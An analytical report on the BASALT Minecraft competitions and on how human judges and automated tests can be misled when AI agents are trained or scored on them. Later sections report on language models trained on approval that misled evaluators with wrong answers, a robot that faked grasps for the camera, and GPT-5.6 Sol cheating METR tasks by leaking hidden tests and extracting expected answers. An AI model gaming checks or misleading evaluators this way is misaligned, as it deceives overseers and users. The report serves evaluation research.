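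The NotYourRL team planned to follow Ibarz and colleagues in learning a reward from both comparisons and demonstrations. It ran short of time to collect human comparisons, so it generated labels by rule. Clips from human demonstrations always ranked above the agent's clips, the agent's clips always ranked above those from a random policy, and later clips ranked above earlier ones. The reward network predicted these labels with over 80 percent accuracy on all four tasks, but training on its reward didn't visibly improve the agent. The team dropped this approach and submitted a network trained by imitation.

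The accuracy figure was misleading because the labels did not come from human judgments. BASALT has no hidden reward, so the team made up a rule to produce them. A network can match these labels by telling smooth human play from clumsy play, without learning what a cave is. The team suspected that the examples were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task, and expected real human comparisons to work better.

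None of the top teams used live human feedback during training, although the rules allowed ten hours of it.

### The 2022 results

For the second competition, the organisers gave entrants a much better starting point, a baseline that fine-tuned OpenAI's VPT (Video PreTraining) on demonstrations of the four tasks. VPT is a large model that had already learned general Minecraft play from videos of people playing. The game also became harder to control. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* announced a new simulator in which agents act much as human players do and have to open the inventory screen to craft an item.

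The number of teams rose from 37 to 63. The judges also rated a random agent and two human experts, who were both organisers. The table includes the top three teams and two lower-placed teams that tried to learn from human comparisons.

| 2022 | Average | MakeWaterfall | FindCave | House | Animal pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.42 | 2.52 | 2.34 | 2.46 |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.28 | 2.52 |
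| GoUp | 0.73 | 1.21 | 0.31 | 1.11 | 0.28 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | −0.10 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.21 | −0.18 | −0.20 |
| Baseline | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.43 | −0.42 | −0.19 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.35 | −0.36 | −0.41 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.23 | −0.57 | −0.31 | −0.41 |
| Random | −1.35 | −1.29 | −1.80 | −1.16 | −1.14 |

The text of the 2022 retrospective by Milani and colleagues gives GoUp's overall score as 2.09, but GoUp's four scores in the paper's table add up to 2.91 and average 0.73. The BEDD paper also gives 0.73, as does the leaderboard that voggite's main developer reprints in his thesis, *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (Ishida, 2024), so 2.09 is almost certainly a mistake.

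GoUp scored 0.73, which was 1.44 below the weaker of the two human players in the same table. That gap was more than twice GoUp's lead over UniTeam. GoUp's score can't be compared with the 0.67 that KAIROS scored the year before.

GoUp noticed that in all four tasks the agent walks around, finds a target and then does something there. A fine-tuned version of VPT did the walking. Other networks, trained on about 26,000 labelled images, recognised caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. A state machine connected these parts, and scripts did most of the building. For the house, the agent ran fixed sequences of actions that put up pillars, walls and a door, and it used straight lines in the image to keep facing the right way. If the ground wasn't flat, a script dug or placed blocks to level it, and moved the agent elsewhere if that failed.

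UniTeam's agent copied people more literally. It used VPT to turn its current situation into a list of numbers, searched the demonstrations for the most similar recorded moment, and repeated what the human player had done next. It searched again when the two situations became too different, or after 128 steps (about six seconds). It was the best of the artificial agents at finding caves, but scored close to average on the three building tasks.

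The third-placed team, voggite, improved the behavioral cloning baseline by giving more weight to rare but important actions. It also hand-coded some of the switches between stages of a task. For example, once the agent had emptied its bucket to make a waterfall, it was supposed to stop looking for a site and climb down to take a picture.

In 2022, KAIROS replaced its scripts with a combination of demonstrations and a reward learned from people's comparisons of videos of its agent, and it finished ninth. KABasalt planned a similar approach and spent much of its effort making VPT compatible with the imitation library. Both teams scored slightly below the baseline.

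These two results are weak evidence against learning from comparisons. The teams had four months, and the organisers retrained finalists' agents for at most four days on one old graphics processor. KABasalt's difficulties came largely from incompatible software, and a gap of 0.04 or 0.06 below the baseline is too small to mean much. But the competition produced no evidence that a reward learned from human comparisons improves an agent on these tasks.

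### The dispute over scripts

The argument about hand-written behaviour began when Shah announced the first competition online. One commenter found it less interesting than it had sounded because entrants could use handcrafted rewards and heuristics, meaning rules of thumb written as code. The commenter would have preferred that the designers not know the task in advance, so that the system had to learn it from demonstrations or a description. Another objection was that the tasks were too simple, and that with a massive amount of work someone might solve the waterfall task without machine learning, in a way that wouldn't help with a harder task.

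Shah replied that people who deploy AI systems do know the task in advance, and that he didn't want to ban strategies they could use. The organisers had already rejected a couple of tasks because handcrafted rewards or heuristics might solve them. Shah said he was a bit more worried about heuristics than about handcrafted rewards. But he predicted that heuristics wouldn't be enough either, unless someone put in so much effort that learning from demonstrations would have been quicker.

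He was right that heuristics would not solve the tasks, since neither winner performed like a person. But scripts were still the best strategy available. The winners of both years used them heavily, and both did best on the waterfall task, which the objector had picked out. Learning also wasn't quicker. Labelling tens of thousands of images is a lot of work, but no team that relied mainly on learning matched GoUp in 2022, however much effort it put in.

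The labels also contained little information about what people wanted. GoUp used them to train networks to recognise a sheep or a flat piece of ground. Programmers who had read the task descriptions wrote the instructions that a pen needs two animals of the same kind, or that a house needs a door. GoUp's score is therefore evidence that a small team can translate these four descriptions into code fairly well. It doesn't show whether an algorithm can infer a goal from feedback, which the competition was meant to encourage.

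Milani and colleagues cited KAIROS in 2022 as an example of a team that followed the competition's intent but scored badly. They tried to reward such teams with the research prizes. Each of five advisers chose a team to receive $1,000, mostly favouring elegant and ambitious ideas even when the scores were low. Two advisers chose UniTeam, two chose KABasalt and one chose KAIROS.

That came to $5,000, compared with $14,000 for the top three places, so a team that mainly wanted prize money still had good reason to write scripts. The organisers suggested that future competitions supply a wider range of baselines, so entrants who want to learn from feedback would have working code to build on. This seems sensible given how much time KABasalt spent getting two pieces of software to work together.

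### How reliable the rankings are

The judges declared draws in 80 percent of the 2021 matches. The 2022 judges were more decisive, though less so on the two village tasks.

| 2022 | Comparisons | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 722 | 28% |
| MakeWaterfall | 682 | 31% |
| Animal pen | 914 | 44% |
| House | 731 | 44% |

About 1,900 of the 3,049 comparisons had a winner, so each of the 17 competitors had an average of about 56 decisive comparisons per task. The organisers collected more comparisons for the pen task because so many had ended in draws.

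Better agents and different judges may explain part of the fall in draws, but the 2022 pool also included human players and a random agent, which the 2021 leaderboard doesn't list. Matches against these are presumably easy to decide, so the lower draw rate doesn't prove that judges had become better at telling similar entries apart. UniTeam and voggite, in second and third place, were only 0.07 apart, about as close as KAIROS and obsidian had been. GoUp's lead of 0.60 looks much more reliable.

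The organisers rejected 417 of the judges' 2022 answers, or 12 percent, for reasons such as duplicated or irrelevant text. The remaining answers came from 65 people, and the most active supplied only a tenth of them, so no single judge's taste decided the ranking.

In 2021, the public leaderboard's order was completely different from the final ranking, which Shah and colleagues attributed to too few evaluations. Entrants who used the leaderboard to decide whether a change to their agent had helped were mostly reacting to noise. Shah and colleagues advised future organisers to make the leaderboard accurate or remove it.

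The disagreement is weak evidence against the final ranking, which was based on thousands of verdicts from paid judges. A better check would be to show the same videos to a new group of judges and compare the two rankings. Neither retrospective describes such a check.

### What the detailed questions add

Answers to the specific questions on the 2022 form can help explain why an agent lost, which an overall verdict doesn't do. These answers and the overall verdicts total 27,905 judgements in BEDD. Milani and colleagues used some of these judgements to compare GoUp, UniTeam, the baseline, the random agent and the two human players.

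GoUp made waterfalls almost as often as humans did. It did much worse on every other waterfall question, including whether it had chosen a good location and taken a good picture. This fits an agent that is scripted to empty a bucket but can't judge scenery. A program that checked only for a waterfall would have rated GoUp almost as highly as a person, but the judges' overall verdicts put it 0.73 behind the weaker human player and 1.21 behind the stronger one.

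On FindCave, the answers helped to locate a fault. GoUp searched reasonably well and went to places where caves were likely, but it had trouble finding them. Milani and colleagues suspect that the fault lay in the network meant to recognise caves. A developer could act on that diagnosis but would learn little from a score of 0.31.

They also recommend using the random agent to check whether judges are answering sensibly. It should score badly on every question except the one about harming the village, because an agent that achieves nothing also does little damage. No algorithm beat the human players on any question.

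Only 394 matches were between two of the six competitors, or about 33 per competitor on each task. That is enough data to show a large gap between GoUp and a person, but not to rank agents that are nearly equal.

The judges' written reasons were less useful when a program sorted them by tone. In matches involving the random agent, 63 percent of the reasons were positive, compared with 65 percent for the baseline, even though the two agents' ratings were a point apart. Milani and colleagues suggest that judges may have been kind because they knew the videos came from players in a competition.

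### Agents since 2022

There seems to have been no BASALT competition since 2022, but researchers still use the tasks. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called Mirror on the 11 worlds for each task from 2022.

Mirror consists of two models. The first, a video planner, generates a short video of what a skilled player would do next from the agent's current position. The second predicts which keys and mouse movements would produce that video. The planner learned from nearly 3,000 hours of Minecraft recordings and then from the BASALT demonstrations. The second model had no prior training on the controls. As the agent tried to follow the planner's videos, this model learned to predict which actions had caused the changes on the screen, so even failed attempts provided training data. After five hours of play, Mirror could follow the plans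 well enough to outperform other learned agents.

Ryu and colleagues used success criteria instead of judges. A cave search succeeded if the agent entered a cave or ravine, and a waterfall succeeded if the agent placed the water and was facing the waterfall at the end. They also scored the published recordings of the 2022 entries. Four of the newer agents they tested are vision-language-action models, which take images and a written instruction and produce actions.

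| Success rate | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, learning from its own play | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, using recorded human actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam (2022) | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS (2022) | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp (2022) | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| Vision-language-action models | 36–45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Humans | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

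One learned agent now nearly matches people at finding caves and equals GoUp's scripts at making waterfalls. Every learned agent failed every time at building the pen and the house, and only GoUp's scripts had any success. GoUp succeeded on 91 percent of its attempts at the house, but the 2022 judges rated its houses far below those of the human players.

Each agent's percentage matches a whole number of successes out of 11, so Ryu and colleagues presumably counted one run per world. On that count, Mirror beat UniTeam by nine successes to seven on caves, which could easily be luck, and by four to none on the waterfall. If the two agents were equally good and had four waterfall successes between them, Mirror would get all four about once in 22 times.

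They also describe Mirror as the first agent, to their knowledge, to make waterfalls through learned behaviour alone. Their comparison leaves out voggite, which came second to GoUp on this task among the 2022 teams. Ishida says voggite made a waterfall in many of its runs. The claim may still hold, because voggite had some hand-coded turning points, but leaving voggite out makes the older learned agents look weaker than they were.

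The vision-language-action models were built for other tests. The main results for one of them, *OpenHA* (2025), come from more than 800 tasks that its developers designed and checked by hand, such as fighting particular monsters. Ryu and colleagues found that such models had trouble following BASALT's task descriptions.

General-purpose AI systems have become good enough to finish Minecraft. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes four agents that defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, after 27 hours in a newly generated world. They controlled their characters by writing programs for a library of bot commands, while BASALT agents have to work from the screen image and use a keyboard and mouse. Code can also easily check whether the dragon is dead, so the result doesn't show how well such agents would build a house that suits its village.

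Judges could use BEDD to compare Mirror with the 2022 competitors, which would make it easier to rank. Mirror makes waterfalls about as often as GoUp does, but we won't know whether its waterfalls are more beautiful until judges watch them.

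## How human judges can be misled

A BASALT verdict records only that a judge preferred one video to another. To conclude that the preferred agent did more of what the task's author wanted, you have to assume the judge saw the relevant behaviour, understood the task well enough to recognise good work, and wanted the same thing as the author.

### What a video hides

Some goals are easy to judge from a short clip, such as a backflip, where a viewer can see everything that makes it good. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a person taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by making about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip, and the resulting flip looked less elegant.

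A grasp is hard to judge because it depends on depth, which a flat image shows poorly. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding it. The robot need not have intended to deceive anyone. The evaluators preferred clips that looked like a grasp, and training reinforced whatever produced such clips. OpenAI solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators estimate depth.

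Anyone who watched the boat in the lagoon could tell that something was wrong. The people judging the robot watched it all along and still made the mistake. A second group of judges who saw the same clips would probably have approved of the robot too.

BASALT's videos have a different weakness. They show the player's view, so the agent controls the camera. If an agent leaves a gap in the fence of its animal pen and never turns towards it, a judge can't know. The organisers guarded against this in the house task by requiring the player to finish by turning slowly so that all the walls and the roof are visible, according to the task descriptions that Milani and colleagues reprint. The description of the pen task includes no such requirement.

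The two BASALT retrospectives and the BEDD paper report no submission that misled the judges. This is only weak evidence that the judges are hard to fool, because the organisers had no second measure of success that could have exposed a mistaken verdict. Also, none of the top three teams in either year trained on people's verdicts, so the agents had little opportunity to learn what fools people, and BASALT has hardly tested how its judges would cope with an agent trained to please them.

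### Judges in a hurry

Even when a video shows everything, a judge may not watch all of it. In 2022, a player could spend up to 12 minutes on the house task, and the people who recorded demonstrations took 391 seconds on average. Milani and colleagues report that judges spent an average of 375 seconds on each comparison for this task, although they had two videos to watch and a form to fill in. Some agents may have stopped early, which would have shortened their videos. If not, many judges must have skipped parts or sped up the videos.

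Judges received the same fee however long they took, which gave them a reason to hurry. They worked faster than the organisers expected and earned about $44 an hour instead of $15. The organisers could reject careless answers, but they couldn't pay extra for correct ones because these tasks have no answer key.

The qualifying quiz was also easy to pass. It had eight questions with several checkboxes each, and a candidate passed by correctly ticking or leaving blank at least 65 percent of the boxes. Someone who ticked boxes at random would get about half of them right. The quiz probably excluded most people who had never played Minecraft, but a judge could pass it and still be unable to tell whether a house suits a desert village.

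### Judges who want something else

Judges who watch carefully and know the game may still care about different things than the task's author does. Shah and colleagues wanted entrants in the competition to optimize for the raters' judgments anyway, but conceded that real applications need more than that.

That rule is reasonable for awarding a prize but less suited to measuring intent, because it makes the raters' verdict the definition of success, much as a hidden-reward test does with its code. A BASALT score shows how well an agent pleases a group of Minecraft players who have read a paragraph of instructions. It reflects the task author's intent only as far as those players share it, and the competition had no way to measure how far they did. The organisers could have judged a sample of the matches themselves and compared their verdicts with the raters', but neither retrospective reports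 such a comparison.

There may also be no single intent to recover. In a footnote about systems that recommend online content, Shah and colleagues note that people can reasonably disagree about what improves a user's well-being, and that learning from feedback can only match a particular person's view. The BASALT form raised a similar problem when it asked judges which player seemed more human-like. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that they never specified whether this meant like a novice or an expert, so two judges could give opposite answers and both be right.

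### Answers trained to win approval

The clearest measurements of misled judges come from studies of language models, because researchers can choose questions with known answers and count the judges' mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model for human approval makes its errors harder to spot. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the comparison method when it is applied to language models.

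The experiments used two tasks. In one, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, another model wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

Training the models on live human approval would have been too expensive, so Wen and colleagues used substitutes. For the story questions, they trained two reward models. One learned from people's earlier judgements of arguments about such stories, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two language models. For the programs, the reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule after a pilot study in which people checked programs with an average of 2.4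 simple tests of their own.

Real people then judged the outputs from before and after training, without knowing which model produced them. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per story question and could consult the story. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program, and could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

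| | Story questions, reward from judged arguments | Story questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

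Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The last row counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the two figures are comparable. The story questions had two possible answers, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. In the first column, evaluators who had the story in front of them were wrong more often than that after training.

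The evaluators put as much effort into judging the trained model as the original. Evaluators of the story questions used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540. Between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators, depending on the case, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people. Models trained on actual correctness, as a control, got better at the tasks, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often.

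This can happen without any contact with the final judges, as it did with the programs. Before training, a wrong program usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, although the model had never seen them. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27 percent of the full test set, compared with 58 percent for the earlier model's program, but only the trained model's program got past the evaluator. The trained model's wrong programs were also more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so people found them harder to read and relied even more on their tests.

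Replacing the judges therefore isn't enough if the new ones take the same shortcuts. The evaluators' verdicts correlated almost as strongly with the two-test rule (0.59) as with one another (0.63), and less strongly with actual correctness (0.49). A model trained on the rule was learning to satisfy the average evaluator's habits.

### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but during training the code cut them to fewer than 500. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they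 could only reward an argument for sounding right, and the model being trained usually lacked the information it needed to find the correct answer.

In a rerun of the original setup, the trained model answered about 98 percent of questions with the same letter. Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer model that could read the whole story, let it reason before answering, and gave the reward model the full text too. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas the original model's had stayed near 50 percent.

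When Chandna and colleagues put the cuts back but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, the original pattern, in which the learned reward rose while accuracy fell, didn't return. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the new model or the added reasoning must have helped make that pattern disappear. The researchers didn't have enough computing time to test these two changes separately. They also reran only the version with the Chatbot Arena reward and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

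The criticism is weaker for the programs, although the study's code cut off the problem description in about 30 percent of cases and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues say in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that they would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the effect for programs.

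In a reply included in the same post, the original researchers argue that cutting off long texts is common in training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have to do it. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. Many real judges do lack that time, but the original paper didn't mention the choice and presented its setup as standard practice.

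The critique leaves it unclear how often ordinary training produces misleading answers, but it weakens the finding about judges less. The evaluators had the full story or could run the program, and they had a financial incentive to be right, but they still accepted more wrong answers, whatever had made those answers persuasive. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and say that optimising for users' feedback has already led commercial systems to mislead people.

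Their explanation, that a model that can't find the right answer can still raise its reward by sounding convincing, also applies to BASALT. Learned agents in Minecraft have similar trouble with the house task, and none of those in Ryu and colleagues' comparison succeeded at it. If someone trained such an agent on judges' verdicts, it might well learn to make a pile of blocks look more like a house from the front before it learned to build a house.

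### Votes on a public leaderboard

In Chatbot Arena, as in BASALT, people compare two competitors and a rating system turns their choices into a ranking. But Chatbot Arena's judges are volunteers who write their own questions, and nobody checks whether they know the answers. Wen and colleagues describe them as mostly untrained and anonymous, and say they spend perhaps a minute on a vote. Companies use the resulting ratings to evaluate, train and advertise their models.

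A company can exploit such a leaderboard by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could do this through private testing on Chatbot Arena. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4.

Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will, on average, be about 20 points too high. The operators replied that they invite every company to submit more models, and that it isn't unfair to one company if another chooses to submit more. This addresses who may use the advantage, but the highest rating is still too high.

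New votes on the released model would gradually correct the part of its lead that came from luck, but not the part that came from style. If the versions differ in tone or length, picking the winner also means picking the style voters like best, and later voters will probably like it too. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve of flawed answers when they are assertive, flattering or long. In one study they summarise, a model trained on a reward learned from users' upvotes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, produced longer and worse answers.

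The BASALT organisers paid for final judging only once, after the deadline, so a team couldn't send the final judges 27 agents and keep the one they preferred. It is harder to keep style from influencing the judges, because an agent that moves smoothly and looks purposeful may win matches against a clumsier agent that did the task better.

### What better judging can fix

The specific questions on BASALT's form make it harder for judges to rely only on a general impression. A judge who has to say whether the pen has a proper exit must at least look for one. The questions don't help when the video is misleading, because a judge who believes that the hand is holding the object will also say that the hand grasped it. Wen and colleagues asked only whether each output was correct, and leave open whether more detailed feedback would be harder to exploit.

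Written justifications work well for identifying judges who aren't trying, and Milani and colleagues found that they helped substantially in removing poor answers. But a sincere judge who has been fooled can also write an excellent justification. In the story task, one evaluator agreed with a wrong answer and cited its statistics, which the model had made up. The researchers could learn from that comment because they already knew the answer was wrong, whereas nobody knows the correct answer for a BASALT match.

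Calibration examples should reduce misunderstandings about the standard judges are meant to apply. BASALT's judges, for instance, could watch sample videos with explanations of why the attempts were good. But examples can't prepare judges for a trick nobody has seen yet. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators practice examples and checked their error rates beforehand, and the trained models' outputs still misled them.

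Expertise seems to offer only limited protection. The students knew Python well, and some had done competitive programming, but their error rate after training was still 46 percent. The experiment didn't compare them with stronger or weaker programmers, so we can't tell from it how much better a real expert would have done. For BASALT, the most useful expert might be the person who wrote the task, since they at least know what they wanted.

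Giving judges more time has better support, though the evidence is indirect. The correct answers to the story questions came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit, which suggests that people can answer more of these questions correctly when they aren't rushed, but Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit. Paying BASALT judges by the minute, or checking that they had played both videos to the end, would at least remove the reason to rush. More time wouldn't have helped OpenAI's evaluators, because their clips didn't contain the information they needed.

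One remedy is to give judges more information about the scene, and BASALT could go further than drawing lines on a video. Organisers could save the finished Minecraft world and let judges walk around in it, open the gate and look behind the house. Judges could then see most of what a first-person video leaves out, but judging would be slower and more expensive.

Access doesn't guarantee that judges will look in the right place. The programmers could run every program as often as they liked within their ten minutes, but they missed errors because they kept trying simple inputs. A judge who can walk through a Minecraft house will also have habits, such as checking the door and never the roof. Organisers could counter this by giving judges a different checklist for each match, unseen by entrants beforehand, so that an agent can't do well by getting only the usual things right.

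## What happens when the same behaviour is scored both ways

Scoring the same behaviour with both a programmatic reward and a human judge can expose mistakes in either the code or the judgement. In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used the two methods for different goals. They scored agents by a hidden reward where a task had one, and assessed the backflip and two other new behaviours from video.

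### People and a simulated labeller

Christiano and colleagues used the tasks with a hidden reward to compare people with a simulated labeller. On eight simulated robot tasks, people answered 700 comparisons for each task, taking three to five seconds per answer. The simulated labeller answered 350, 700 or 1,400. They also trained agents directly on the true reward to show what ordinary reinforcement learning could achieve.

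With 700 labels, the comparison method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, although its results varied more. With 1,400 simulated labels, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before a reward, which made the task easier to learn. Human feedback ranged from half as efficient as simulated feedback to equally efficient, depending on the task.

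The exception was Ant, the four-legged robot, where human labels did much better than simulated ones. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The hidden reward included a similar bonus, but the contractors' preference was more useful for learning.

The seven Atari games were harder, and people answered 5,500 comparisons on each. With simulated labels, the method matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. It learned more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached the same level on Space Invaders or Breakout. Human labels usually did about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of simulated labels, and often about as well as 3,300 simulated labels.

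Human feedback worked worst on Qbert, where the agent never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues think short clips of this game may be too confusing to judge. The best result for human feedback came on Enduro, a driving game in which an agent acting at random seldom passes another car and so seldom earns points. The contractors rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and their agent outscored one trained with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm on the game's own points.

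Each of these human-label results comes from a single run, while the simulated-label results are averages of five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. Since the method's results varied widely between seeds in Freire and colleagues' later experiment, the successes on Ant and Enduro and the failure on Qbert may be partly due to luck.

The experiment's design also made it likely that people would agree with the hidden reward. For Hopper, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to prefer the robot whose centre moved to the right, and to break ties by height, which is close to a description of the reward. They also removed the reward's penalty for large joint torques, because a person watching a video can't see torque. The results show that people can pass on a stated rule through comparisons, but they are weaker evidence that the method would recover a goal nobody had spelled out.

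### One game, two goals

For Enduro, there were two versions of the instructions. People were to favour clips in which the agent passed as many cars as possible in one version, and clips in which it stayed level with the other cars in the second. After about 1,300 comparisons under the second version, the agent drove almost exactly alongside other cars for much of the episode, although changes in the background confused it.

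The game awards points for passing cars, so this agent would presumably score poorly. The backflip would likewise score poorly under Hopper's usual reward, which is mainly for moving forward. In both cases, a low return would mean only that the reward was designed for a different goal.

But Christiano and colleagues provided the feedback for these new behaviours themselves, including 800 comparisons for the third, a Half Cheetah that runs on one leg. They presented the videos as evidence of success and didn't ask independent judges to rate the results, though this matters less for a backflip than it would for a subtle task.

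### Software that passes its tests

Programmers often check the same piece of work with both automated tests and human review. Tests are small programs that run the code and compare its output with the right answer. If an AI agent writes the code without seeing the tests, they work much like a hidden reward. In an open-source project, people called maintainers also read each proposed change and decide whether to accept it.

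In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed all the tests 38 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points either way. (In several runs it found the original developer's solution online, and METR excluded these.)

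METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's changes and asked whether a project could accept them without substantial extra work. They rejected all 15, including the four that had passed every test. The table shows how often they found each kind of problem.

| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
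| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor-quality code | 64% | 50% |

Changes that passed the tests were less likely to get the main function wrong, but passing had no clear effect on anything else. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original developer took. It calls these estimates very rough.

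Four passing changes are too few to show how large the gap is. Even if projects would accept half of all such changes, reviewers would reject all four one time in 16. The reviewers also weren't maintainers of the projects, and METR didn't measure how often they would have rejected changes written by people.

The follow-up by METR (2026) dealt with both problems. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. These were mixed with 47 changes by human developers that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

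The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of those human changes. METR treated this as the highest acceptance rate anyone could expect from the review and divided the models' rates by it, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50 percent. The adjusted rates were about 24 points below the automatic test scores, compared with about 35 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

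The 68 percent also reflects how consistent the judges are. A program would have accepted all of those changes again, but maintainers rejected nearly a third of them, either because standards had changed or because maintainers differ in taste. BASALT's organisers could run a similar check by showing judges old matches with known verdicts.

Maintainers rejected some of the code only for its style, and some because it didn't fix the problem or broke something else. The second kind of rejection casts more doubt on the tests, which exist to catch those faults. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models, a difference that the test scores alone would not have shown.

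Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests in open-source projects often check for one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. To check for this, METR gave maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests. The maintainers would have accepted a rejected change on only one of the 27 problems involved. That sample is small, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the whole benchmark flawed, so the exact size of METR's gap is uncertain.

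METR lists other limits of the study. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks and might have recognised some of the human changes. The agents had one attempt each, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a review. Better instructions might fix many of the style faults. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

Test scores also rose about 10 points a year faster than acceptance rates, although this difference mostly disappears if you count only the best model of each period. METR suggested a possible reason for a widening gap in 2025: developers may train models on tasks with automatic tests, so the models improve most at what the tests measure.

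Both studies examined coding agents that worked from written instructions. They didn't test whether an algorithm can learn a goal from human feedback, so their percentages don't apply to BASALT or seals. But a similar gap appears in Minecraft, where GoUp's houses usually met Ryu and colleagues' success criteria without impressing the judges.

### Deciding what counts as success

In those coding studies, people reviewed work that a program had already scored. People can also change the programmatic score itself, as METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows.

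METR summarises a model's ability as a 50 percent time horizon. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), this is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It isn't how long the model can keep running.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

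| If cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations, yet the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. METR doesn't regard any of the numbers as a robust measurement. It normally counts the attempts as failures, but that could understate what the model can do, because a model that takes a shortcut may also be able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. If METR leaves them out, it has no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

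Any cheating that METR missed still counts as success under its standard method. Someone has to decide whether the agent found a clever solution or cheated, and the answer depends on what the task's designer intended. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat.

### Programs as judges

Human judging is expensive, so researchers have tried to automate it. Milani and colleagues hope others will use the human verdicts in BEDD to develop automated judges, which teams could consult before the final human comparisons.

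The simplest checks require no judgement. Milani and colleagues counted the right mouse clicks in human demonstrations as a rough measure of how many blocks a player placed. They found about 180 per episode on the house task, compared with 20 to 40 on the waterfall and pen tasks. An agent that makes only a few right clicks has probably not built a house. But an agent could easily reach 180 clicks without placing any blocks, and Milani and colleagues warn against training on such measures.

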